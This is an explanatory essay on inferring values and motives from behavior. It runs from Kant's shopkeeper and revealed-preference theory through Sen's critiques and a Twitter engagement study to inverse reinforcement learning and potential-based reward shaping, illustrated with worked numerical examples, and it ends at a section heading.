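# When many different motives produce the same behavior, can values be inferred from actions?

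## Motives, values and actions: what the question asks

People infer values from actions in everyday life, and researchers do it in several fields. Economists infer preferences from purchases, psychologists infer social motives from choices in laboratory games, and machine learning researchers infer goals from demonstrations. The inference is difficult in every case because two agents can do the same thing for different reasons.

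In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), better known in English as the *Groundwork*, Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fixed price, so that a child pays no more than an adult. The shopkeeper might do this out of duty, out of fondness for his customers, or because he thinks a good reputation is profitable. Kant concludes that the motive is self-interest, but he infers this from his general view of shopkeepers rather than from the fixed price. He believes that honesty is to their advantage and that they have no special affection for the people they serve. The philosopher David Velleman retells the case with two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one to attract customers and the other only because shortchanging them, which he would prefer to do, would be wrong. Velleman's version suits the question here better because the acts are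 identical and only the motives differ.

Kant thought that no amount of experience could settle such a case with complete certainty. Even when the sharpest self-examination finds no motive except duty, he argued, some hidden impulse of self-love may have been the real cause. An observer can settle for less than certainty, and much of what follows is about how much less.

### The terms

A motive is the consideration that actually moves an agent to perform a particular act, such as a shopkeeper's thought, while serving a child, that the child's parents are good customers. A value is something an agent cares about across many situations, and it gives rise to motives for particular acts. A shopkeeper who values wealth will act on that value both at the counter and when he fills in his tax return.

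A preference is a ranking of options. Both shopkeepers prefer giving the right change to giving too little, but the ranking doesn't include their reasons. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu shot. A utility function, which is a ranking written in numbers, can represent that Miriam prefers being vaccinated to being unvaccinated, and health to flu. It cannot represent that she wants the vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu.

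Machine learning has a more exact vocabulary. The definitions here follow *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. A state is the situation the agent is in, for instance "a child is at the counter with a large coin". A policy represents behavior by giving the probability of each action in each state, say 0.99 for right change and 0.01 for short change. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action, for example one point per coin of profit.

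The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away has γ^t times the weight of the same reward now. Suppose a shopkeeper who cares only about profit can gain 2 extra coins today by shortchanging a customer, but this costs him 1 coin of lost trade on every later day. Discounted to today, that loss is γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) coins. He stays honest if γ = 0.9, because the loss is 9 coins, but cheats if γ = 0.5, because the loss is only 1 coin.

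An observer also needs a behavioral model, an assumption about how goals turn into actions. The simplest is that the agent always picks the best action. A common alternative is the Boltzmann-rational agent, who picks better actions more often but sometimes errs:

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. The sum runs over all available actions b, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. If giving right change is worth 2 and giving short change is worth 1, the shopkeeper gives right change 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3.

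### From motives to actions and back

These pieces form a mapping from an agent's goals, circumstances and way of making choices to a policy. Inference runs from the policy back to the goals, and it fails when the mapping is many-to-one. Velleman's two shopkeepers both give the right change, but from different motives, so any method that infers a single motive from that behavior alone will be wrong about one of them.

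Statisticians call two hypotheses observationally equivalent when both assign the same probability to every possible observation. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) defines a model as identified when no two distinct hypotheses in it are observationally equivalent.

Exact equivalence can occur in ordinary settings. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, study dictator games, in which one person chooses how much money they and a passive second person receive. They note that the same allocation can come from generosity, guilt, a wish to come out ahead or indifference. A simple version of their utility function shows how. Suppose the chooser divides 10 coins and keeps x of them, where x is at least 5.

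- An altruist values each of his own coins at 1 and each of the other person's at 0.4. His utility is x + 0.4(10 − x) = 0.6x + 4.
- A guilt-averse chooser cares nothing for the other person's coins but dislikes being ahead, at a cost of 0.2 per coin of difference. The difference is 2x − 10, so his utility is x − 0.2(2x − 10) = 0.6x + 2.

The constants 4 and 2 drop out when either man compares two splits, so both men rank all these splits alike. If both are Boltzmann-rational with the same β, they also make the same errors at the same rate. This happens because, as Stanley and colleagues point out, a fixed total makes giving to the other person the same act as narrowing the gap. Their own experiment lets the total vary.

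### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Sometimes an observer is ignorant only because the sample is small. This is a problem of estimation, and more data can solve it. Suppose a shopkeeper gives short change in 10% of sales. An estimate of that rate from 100 sales will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, and an estimate from 10,000 sales by about 0.3.

Identification concerns what would stay unknown even with unlimited data. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) traces the distinction between identification and statistical inference to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed asking what an observer could still not infer even knowing the full probability distribution of the observations. *A general theory of identification* (2020) says that statistical inference is about how to learn from data, while identification is about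 what there is to learn from them. An observer who knew exactly how likely each shopkeeper was to give the right change would be no closer to knowing which of them acts from duty.

Identification also comes in degrees. Econometricians call it partial identification when data and assumptions narrow the range of possible answers without reducing it to a single one. Manski explains this with missing data, and the shop gives a simple example. If an observer sees correct change given in 80% of sales and can't see the other 20%, the share of sales with correct change is somewhere between 80% and 100%. Watching ten times as many sales wouldn't narrow that range if 20% were still hidden, but seeing some of the hidden sales would.

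One way to choose among the remaining explanations is to pick the simplest, and some philosophers, including Richard Swinburne, hold that simplicity is evidence of truth. Manski objects that "simplicity" is vague and that he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He would consider all the remaining hypotheses when making a decision. His caution seems justified for motives, since wanting money and following a rule are both simple motives, and it is hard to say which shopkeeper has the simpler one.

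### What a thousand honest sales prove

Probabilities do not remove the difficulty, but they make it precise. In its ratio form, Bayes' rule is

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses that evidence affects the comparison through this ratio and in no other way. Let the prior odds of duty to self-interest be 1 to 3, and let each motive produce right change with probability 0.99 at every sale. One honest sale multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.99, which is 1. A thousand independent honest sales multiply them by 1 a thousand times over. The odds are still 1 to 3.

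The observer does learn something from the sales. Suppose the man might also be a cheat who gives right change only half the time, and the starting probabilities are 10% for duty, 30% for self-interest and 60% for the cheat. Ten honest sales in a row multiply the odds of duty against the cheat by (0.99/0.5)^10, or about 930, which almost rules out the cheat. Duty rises from 10% to about 25%, and self-interest from 30% to about 75%. Honest dealing is therefore evidence that the man acts from duty, but it is equally good evidence that he acts from self-interest, so the odds between the two do not change. Florens and Simoni give the general rule that once the identified part of a model is fixed (here, the policy), the data do not revise the prior on the rest. The data can still change the overall probability of an unidentified hypothesis, as they did with duty, when the prior links it to something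 the data reveal.

The tie holds only if both men are exactly equally likely to deal honestly. If the self-interested man slips in 2% of sales and the dutiful man in 1%, a thousand honest sales multiply the odds of duty by (0.99/0.98)^1000, about 26,000, and the odds then favor duty by roughly 8,500 to 1. This result assumes that the observer knows in advance how often each type slips. If the self-interested shopkeeper might instead slip as rarely as the dutiful one, the tie returns. Bayesians often say that differences in prior opinion disappear as evidence accumulates, but the convergence theorem behind this claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, covers only hypotheses that the evidence can distinguish.

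### What the observer wants to know

How much it matters that several motives fit the same behavior depends on the purpose of the inference. Under Florens and Simoni's definition, a quantity can be identified even when the hypothesis behind it is not, provided that all observationally equivalent hypotheses give that quantity the same value. So the observer can leave the motive open and check whether all the motives that fit the behavior lead to the same answer.

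Predicting what someone will do next in the same setting requires the least knowledge of their motives. Both shopkeepers will give the next customer the right change with probability 0.99, whatever their reasons. Skalse and Abate likewise note that when a machine learns by imitation, the preferences it infers need not match the demonstrator's true intentions. They also prove that, for the standard behavioral models, ambiguity about the reward function does no harm as long as the learner uses the inferred function in the environment where it was learned. They find no such guarantee for new environments.

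Predicting what a shopkeeper will do in a new setting takes more than a record of past sales. Suppose the customer is a stranger who knows nobody in town and will never return. A dutiful shopkeeper still gives the right change with probability 0.99, while a self-interested one does so with probability, say, 0.1. An observer who puts the odds that the shopkeeper is dutiful at 1 to 3 expects an honest sale with probability 0.32. Another observer, who watched the same thousand sales but began with odds of 3 to 1, expects it with probability 0.77. The two agreed on every sale to a regular customer, and they disagree now only because their priors differ. Helping has the same structure. Weiß, Iotzov and colleagues (2022), in *The bright and dark sides of egoism*, observe that egoism and empathy can lead to identical acts of help, but that egoistic help stops once there is no reward to gain or distress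 to escape, while compassionate help continues until the other person is safe. A situation in which the candidate motives predict different actions is a separating test, and an observer who can arrange one no longer has to rely on the prior.

Knowing what is good for the agent requires more than knowing his motives. De Font-Reaulx imagines a person who smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking barely affects his health. An observer might predict every cigarette and know that the smoker's motive is pleasure, but would still be wrong to infer that cigarettes are good for him. To avoid this error, the observer must know what the smoker believes. The observer must also decide whether a person's good depends on what he actually wants or on what he would want if he knew the facts, an ethical question that one cannot settle by observing his behavior. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether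 an AI system should help such a person smoke.

Judging character may require the most, depending on what character is. If it is a disposition to act well across many situations, then judging it means predicting behavior in new settings, and a varied enough record will help. Kant's standard is stricter because he places the moral worth of an act in the principle behind it. Two people who would act alike in every possible situation could still differ in worth, so even complete knowledge of what they would do would not be enough to judge them. Weiß and colleagues note that behavior rarely has a single motive, so a judge of the shopkeeper may have to decide how much of his honesty came from duty and how much from the hope of more customers.

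## What choices reveal: revealed preference and its critics

The economic theory of inferring preferences from actions began as an attempt to do without preferences, when Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 to describe consumer behavior without mentioning utility. Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that economists of the time widely thought utility could not be measured, so Samuelson believed that any theory based on it had a weak empirical basis. He replaced it with a condition on purchases alone, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a consumer who buys one basket of goods when she could afford a second must not buy the second when she could afford the first.

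Samuelson could not use this condition to derive everything that utility theory implies about demand. Hendrik Houthakker did so in 1950 by extending the condition to chains of purchases. If a consumer's purchases reveal that she prefers basket A to B and B to C, no purchase may reveal that she prefers C to A. A consumer who never breaks this rule behaves exactly as if she were maximizing a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases.

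### A test on two shopping trips

Afriat's result is easiest to state with the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, which Hal Varian formulated in 1982. On trip t, the shopper faces prices p^t and buys basket x^t. Any basket x would cost p^t·x at those prices.

- x^t is directly revealed preferred to x if p^t·x^t ≥ p^t·x, meaning that the shopper could have afforded x. The preference is strict if p^t·x^t > p^t·x, because she could then have bought x and had money left over.
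- x^t is revealed preferred to x^s if a chain of direct comparisons leads from x^t to x^s.
- GARP requires that whenever x^t is revealed preferred to x^s, x^s is not strictly directly revealed preferred to x^t.

By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with the quantity of goods ranks every purchased basket at least as high as anything else the shopper could have afforded on that trip.

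Suppose a loaf of bread costs 1 coin and a piece of cheese costs 2 on Monday, and the prices swap on Friday. Anna and Ben each spend 10 coins on Monday and 10 on Friday.

| Shopper | Monday's basket | Friday's basket | Cost of Friday's basket on Monday | Cost of Monday's basket on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 bread, 1 cheese | 4 bread, 2 cheese | 8 | 17 |
| Ben | 2 bread, 4 cheese | 4 bread, 2 cheese | 8 | 8 |

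On Monday Anna could have bought her Friday basket for 8 coins, so Monday's basket ranks strictly above Friday's. On Friday the Monday basket would have cost 17 coins, more than she had, so her choice that day doesn't contradict the ranking and she passes. Ben fails because on each day he could have bought the other day's basket with 2 coins to spare. Each basket therefore ranks strictly above the other, and no utility function of this kind fits his choices.

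For b loaves of bread and c pieces of cheese, Afriat's method gives Anna a function such as

U(b, c) = min{b + 2c − 8, 2b + c − 10}

A basket costs b + 2c on Monday. With 10 coins, the most she can make the first term is 2, and her Monday basket achieves this. On Friday, the most she can make the second term is 0, which her Friday basket achieves.

Other functions fit Anna's purchases equally well. If 4b + 2c − 20 replaces the second term, both purchases still come out best. But the two functions rank some other baskets differently. A basket of 1 loaf and 6 pieces of cheese scores −2 on the first function and −4 on the second, while 5 loaves with no cheese scores −3 on both. Anna could have afforded either basket on Friday and bought neither, so her purchases do not show which she prefers. More purchases at other prices would narrow the possible rankings.

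Observing more of Anna's purchases would not reveal why she ranks the foods as she does. She may like bread, she may be feeding a neighbor who does, or her religion may limit how much cheese she can eat that week. Her utility function contains only quantities of food. *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016) extends Afriat's theorem to lotteries and to consumption over time, which allows economists to test many more kinds of choice, but the result is still a ranking. The altruist and the guilt-averse man who divided 10 coins in the previous section would both pass any such test on those divisions, with the same ranking.

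### Sen: people sometimes choose against their own interest

Philosophers rarely dispute the mathematics of revealed preference, but they disagree about whether a preference is nothing more than a pattern in choices, a view Beck calls behaviorism about preference. The economist Amartya Sen attacked this view in three papers over twenty years.

*Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how choices can mislead us about preferences. In a common version, police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves 2 years, and if both confess, each serves 10. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves 20. Each suspect shortens his own sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Suppose each cares only about his own sentence but stays silent because he keeps to a rule against letting a partner down. An economist who infers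 preferences from choices will wrongly conclude that each man prefers the results of silence, because each is acting against his own ranking of the results.

The argument assumes that people sometimes follow a rule against their own ranking of outcomes, and that "preference" means that ranking. A behaviorist can reject the second assumption and define preference as whatever the suspect chooses. He is then not mistaken about what the suspect prefers, but he can no longer conclude that the suspect is better off for getting what he "preferred".

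Peter and Schmid's *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005) presents the argument of Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) as depending on a distinction between narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A person acts from sympathy when other people's fortunes affect his own well-being, for instance when the thought of someone being tortured makes him ill. He acts from commitment when he would feel no worse but thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to do something about it. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) says that commitment can lead us to an outcome "that we don't subjectively prefer".

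Sen shows why the difference between sympathy and commitment matters with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the smaller one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. The reply is fair if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because his friend's enjoyment would then have made up for his loss. It is unfair if he would have made the same choice out of commitment to good manners, because the small apple would then have left him worse off.

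If some choices come from commitment, and commitment can make the chooser worse off, we cannot measure welfare from choices alone. Sen thinks economists miss this because they give each person one preference ordering and use it for everything. In a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, he says this ordering is supposed to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarize his idea of what should be done and describe what he actually does. Sen writes that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

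One response is to treat preferences as rankings that take in every consideration the person finds relevant, as the philosopher Daniel Hausman does, according to Beck. Moral commitments are then part of the ranking, and the silent suspect prefers silence after all. This is a reasonable use of the word "preference", and it ties preference more closely to choice. But it supports Sen on welfare, because a ranking that includes the suspect's loyalty to his partner cannot also be a ranking of what is good for him.

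### The guest and the last apple

Sen's third paper is about consistency itself. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. His example is a dinner guest. One apple remains in the basket, and she takes nothing, because she thinks it rude to take the last one. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, set the case out in symbols. Let x be taking nothing, y one apple and z the other, and let C give the option she picks from each menu:

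C({x, y}) = {x}
C({x, y, z}) = {y}

The first choice ranks taking nothing above taking the apple, and the second reverses that ranking, although x and y were on both menus. This breaks the weak axiom. It also breaks condition α, which requires that an option someone picks from a menu still be picked when other options are removed. No single ranking of x, y and z produces both choices. Yet the guest isn't confused, and anyone who knows her manners could have predicted both choices.

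New information can also cause such a reversal. In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he would stay home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because he would learn something about his host from the offer. His choices have the same form as the apple guest's and break the same axiom, so an observer who saw the choices only as symbols could not tell whether manners or new information caused the reversal.

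Bossert and Suzumura restore consistency by adding the norm to the model. They list the pairs of menu and option that the norm forbids. Here the only such pair is the menu {x, y} and the apple y. A choice then shows a preference only over the other options the norm allowed. The norm left the guest no alternative to x on the short menu, so her taking nothing there isn't evidence of her tastes. On the long menu she was free to choose and took an apple. A ranking that puts apples above nothing now fits both choices. An economist could get the same result by treating "the last apple" and "an apple when another remains" as two different options, so that the guest's choices no longer conflict.

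Both repairs can make the consistency test impossible to fail. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on where the norm comes from, so an observer could invent one that forbids every option the guest happened to decline. Any behavior would then count as consistent. Redescription has the same problem. If the apple counts as a new option whenever anything about the situation changes, no choice the guest makes can violate the axiom. To keep the test meaningful, the observer needs a reason to say that being the last apple matters while, say, the color of the basket does not. That reason comes from knowing what guests care about, so the observer must know something about their motives before testing their consistency.

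### Gul and Pesendorfer: economics without minds

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer accept that choices leave motives open but deny that economists should care. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) find three claims in Gul and Pesendorfer's essay *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). The first is that only evidence about choices should count for or against an economic theory. The second is that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. The third is that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximization of some function. By the second claim, altruism and guilt aversion are not rival explanations of how the 10 coins are divided, as long as the choices only involve dividing fixed totals.

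Gul and Pesendorfer argue mainly that economics and psychology have different subjects. Economic models make no assumptions about the brain, so no fact about the brain can refute them. The slides of *The idea of neuroeconomics* illustrate this with risk aversion. A neuroscientist may trace it to fear and to the amygdala, a brain region. An economist means that the person's utility function is concave, so each extra coin adds less utility than the one before. Both can be right, because they are talking about different things. *A Verdict on Mindless Economics*, an essay that also makes some criticisms, calls this argument perfectly sensible and compares it to dismissing a study of cats that claims to disprove a theorem about prime numbers.

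The two economists accept psychology as a source of ideas, but they exclude how people arrive at their choices from the finished model. In *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, Harrison and Ross object that they draw this line arbitrarily, dismissing some facts about how people process information while admitting others.

Dietrich and List reject the restriction of evidence to choices. They note that sciences gain new kinds of evidence as their instruments improve, and they see no reason why economics should be an exception. They also deny that a theory can only be about its evidence. An archaeologist digs up pots to learn how people lived, and her theory is about the people. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that economists already rely on evidence other than choices, because their standard theories have content that no choice procedure could reveal.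 Game theory is a plausible example, since it gives each player a utility for outcomes that only the other player can bring about.

These objections seem right in principle, but they matter less for everyday demand forecasting, where an economist may well not need to know why people buy bread. The position is most limiting when someone asks whether people are doing well. Dietrich and List note that Gul and Pesendorfer are skeptical of nearly all such judgments. Gul and Pesendorfer would let economists ask only whether an outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could move one person up their revealed ranking without moving someone else down. Under that restriction, economists cannot say that a person chose badly, or that two people with identical purchases fared differently.

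### Thoma: beliefs about options, but not motives

Another defense of revealed preference begins by conceding something about the mind, in answer to the objection that a choice can't reveal a preference unless we know what the person believed. Beck retells a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would be bad at predicting what she eats next.

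Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that such cases call only for a "limited mentalism" about options. The economist has to describe the options to fit what the person believes about them, but can still treat preference as a pattern in choices. Beck sets out Thoma's two conditions: the description must agree with the person's beliefs, provided these are consistent with one another, and it must include any feature the person perceives whose presence or absence would change their choice.

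The second condition handles the dinner guest well. She notices that the apple is the last one, and this changes what she does, so the description of the apple includes "last". The condition also handles a case from Dietrich and List, in which someone always takes the second-largest slice of cake out of politeness and so breaks the weak axiom. The economist doesn't have to ask why the feature matters to the person in either case.

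In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma thinks there is a positive reason to leave minds out of the economist's account of preference. Thoma's example is a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for a meeting. A consistent ranking has to include a preference for coffee on days without an important meeting and tea on days with one. Thoma doubts that the woman thinks this on an ordinary morning, when she simply wants coffee. If Thoma is right, the preferences in the economist's model are not the desires that people ordinarily mention to explain themselves.

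Beck answers that a preference need not be conscious. It could be whatever mechanism leads the woman to choose coffee on some days and tea on others. He adds that ascribing such a preference to someone helps to explain her choices, because it rules out some of the mechanisms that could lie behind them. An economist who watched the woman only on quiet days would give her a function that always ranks coffee higher. That function fits her choices so far but is wrong about the mechanism, because she would choose tea before a meeting. Beck concludes that behaviorists, who say nothing about mechanisms, give up this kind of explanation. They can still reject the coffee-only function, though, as long as they take preferences to cover what a person would choose as well as what she has chosen.

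Beck's criticism of the second condition is harder to answer. He argues that a feature changes someone's choice because her preferences respond to it, so Thoma's economist is in effect collecting information about motivation. This seems right, but the information falls short of a full motive. An economist can establish that the guest avoids taking the last apple without learning whether she is polite, worried about gossip or hoping that a hungrier guest will take it. An economist using Thoma's method may need to know what people respond to, but not why, so the method cannot distinguish these three guests.

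A simpler complaint is that if a preference consists of choices, it cannot explain them. "She ordered the vegetarian dish because she prefers it" would mean only that she ordered it because she orders it. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) replies that explanations need not cite causes, because showing that many separate choices fit one pattern also explains them. If so, revealed preferences can explain behavior, but they do not identify what moved the person to act.

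### When clicks stand in for welfare

Many economists do not share Gul and Pesendorfer's restraint about welfare. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of Danish car taxes by Gillingham and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences about cars from how they buy and trade them. The model implies that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on gasoline would make most citizens better off, while raising tax revenue and cutting carbon emissions. Rawat and Rust stress that a model that only summarized behavior could not have supported the claim about welfare. That claim also requires assuming that people's choices are a good guide to what benefits them. This assumption is fairly safe for a purchase as large and deliberate as a car.

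Inferring preferences from choices is less safe when the choices are small and quick. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford imagines a man who insists that he loves classical music while his Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in a year. Most people would trust his listening history over his word. But those hours could include music he put on for his children, or left playing because he couldn't be bothered to change it.

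*The Inversion Problem* (2024), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, names this difficulty. Designers often train an algorithm to predict behavior when they want to know the state of mind behind it. A recommender system predicts clicks, but its designers hope to learn what users want, and people click without thinking. A system trained on a radiologist's diagnoses predicts what she will say in the moment, but the hospital wants her considered judgment, and tired experts make systematic errors. The designers would have to work backwards from the behavior to the state of mind, which is the inversion.

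Better prediction does not solve the problem. Suppose users click on an infuriating post 30% of the time and on a useful one 20% of the time, but 10% are glad to have seen the infuriating post and 60% are glad to have seen the useful one. A system that ranks posts by predicted clicks will put the infuriating post first even if its predictions are perfect, and more click data will not change the order. A consistency test would not catch the error either, because people who always click on whatever makes them angry are consistent.

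Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll, Yike Wang and colleagues measured this gap on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected about ten tweets from the top of each person's personalized timeline, which Twitter ranked largely by predicted engagement such as likes, replies and shares. They also collected about ten tweets that each person would have seen if the timeline had shown the newest tweets first. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

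Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm picked expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological timeline. Hostility toward the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's picks, compared with 38% in the chronological timeline. Participants also reported that the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about the other side.

Participants said they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection for tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but preferred the chronological selection for political tweets, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore some guide to what people wanted to see, but it was least reliable where a reply could come from outrage as easily as from approval. Both differences are small and concern immediate reactions. The study did not change what participants saw from day to day, so it does not show how either timeline affects people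 over months.

The researchers also tried ranking each person's tweets by that person's own answers. The resulting feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility. But part of the improvement came from showing people fewer tweets from the other political side, which could leave them in an echo chamber. Even if the participants reported their wishes accurately, a feed based on those wishes may not be the best one for them.

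## Different reward functions that produce the same behavior

Afriat's method treats each shopping trip as a separate choice, but many choices affect which options are available later. Someone who accepts a job decides how she will spend today and also what she will be able to do tomorrow. To explain her decision, an observer has to work out how much she values today's work and how much she values what it leads to, and many answers may fit her behavior.

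Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this problem its standard form in machine learning. In the simplest version, the observer knows the states, the actions, how each action leads from one state to the next, the discount factor, and the agent's whole policy. The observer assumes that this policy is optimal and tries to find the reward function that the agent is maximizing. Ng and Russell wanted to use this method to teach machines skills by showing them an expert, and to find out what natural systems, such as animals, are trying to achieve.

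### When a reward makes a policy optimal

Suppose a commuter, Clara, starts each day either at Home or at the Office. She can stay or go to the other place, where she will start the next day. Her discount factor γ is 0.5. When she is at Home she goes to the Office, and once there she stays.

Ng and Russell's condition is easiest to state when the reward depends only on the state. Every action in a state then brings the same reward today, so the actions differ only in where they lead. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition this way. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every state s and every action a,

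Σ P(s' | s, π(s))·V(s') ≥ Σ P(s' | s, a)·V(s')

Here P(s' | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s', the sums run over all next states s', and V(s') is the total discounted reward from following the policy from s' onward. In words, the next states must be worth at least as much, on average, under the agent's action as under any other.

Let a day at home be worth h to Clara and a day at the office o. If she starts at the office and stays, she gets o + 0.5o + 0.25o + … = 2o. If she starts at home and goes to the office tomorrow, she gets h + 0.5 × 2o = h + o. Her policy takes her to the office from both states, so it is optimal exactly when 2o ≥ h + o, which simplifies to o ≥ h. Her behavior therefore shows only that a day at the office is worth at least as much to her as a day at home. The rewards could be 5 for the office and 1 for home, or −1 and −100.

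They could also both be zero. If every reward is zero, every course of action has a total value of zero, so whatever Clara does is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that any constant reward has the same effect. An observer can therefore always find a reward function that fits someone's behavior without looking at that behavior.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy better than its alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, a simple version of this rule gives Clara 1 for the office and −1 for home. Home gets −1 because that makes the margin as wide as possible, but nothing Clara did shows that she dislikes being there. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir later showed that Ng and Russell's method amounts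 to choosing the most probable reward function under a prior that favors rewards of zero. So the method relies on a prior, as the observer of the two shopkeepers had to, although Ng and Russell did not present it that way.

### Potential shaping

An observer could rule out the zero reward by assuming that Clara cares where she is. Other alternatives are harder to rule out. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which changes to a reward function leave the optimal policy alone. The question matters to engineers, who often speed up a machine's learning by adding rewards as hints and don't want the hints to change what it finally learns. One safe method is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to replace the reward r with

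r'(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)

where E[Φ(s')] is the average potential of the next state. This change is potential shaping.

It works like a loan at a fair rate of interest. An agent that moves to state s' receives γΦ(s') today and pays back Φ(s') tomorrow. Discounted to today, the repayment is worth γΦ(s'), exactly what the agent received. Over a whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards are

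[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens all the way along. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no action can change it, because s₀ is the state the agent is already in. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount:

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

An optimal agent makes the same choices as before, since the best action hasn't changed. A Boltzmann-rational agent also makes the same errors at the same rate. In the formula for its choice probabilities, every exponential is now multiplied by exp(−βΦ(s)), which cancels from the numerator and denominator.

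### Two commuters

Clara's reward now depends on her action as well as her location. She gets 1 for going to the office or staying there, and 0 for staying at home or leaving the office. A second commuter, David, has Clara's rewards after shaping with Φ(Home) = 0 and Φ(Office) = 10. Shaping adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 to his reward for going to the office, changes his reward for staying there by 5 − 10 = −5, and subtracts 10 from his reward for leaving.

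| State and action | Clara's reward | David's reward | Clara's action value | David's action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Home, go | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Office, stay | 1 | −4 | 2 | −8 |
| Office, go | 0 | −10 | 1 | −9 |

Staying at the office for good gives Clara 1 a day, so its action value is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Going there from home is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If she stays at home for a day first, or leaves the office for a day and then returns, she gets 0 today and 2 from tomorrow, which is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

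David loses 4 a day at the office, so staying there is worth −4/(1 − 0.5) = −8. Going there from home is still worth 6 + 0.5 × (−8) = 2, while waiting a day first is worth only 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Once he is at the office, leaving is worth −10 + 0.5 × 2 = −9, which is worse than the −8 for staying.

Both therefore go to the office and stay there. If they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, each takes the better action 73% of the time in either state, because that action is always worth 1 more than the other. An observer could not tell which was which from their movements, however long the record.

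Their lives may still be very different. Clara seems to like her work a little. David could be a man who took a signing bonus for a job he hates and would have to pay a large penalty for quitting. Suppose someone drove them both home one night without their choosing it. If the rewards measure well-being, Clara would be no better or worse off, since being at home and being at the office are both worth 2 to her, while David would gain 10. Their behavior can't show this difference because it depends only on how actions in the same state compare, not on how good one state is relative to another.

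Watching the two commuters before they settled into their habits might not tell us more, at least if they were machines that learn by trial and error. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout its training as one that receives none but starts with estimates of each state's value that are higher by Φ(s). For a broad class of ways of choosing actions, the two learners also behave identically. An observer who watched such a learner from the first day could not tell whether it had David's rewards, or had Clara's and began by overestimating the office's value by 10.

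### What the policy does fix

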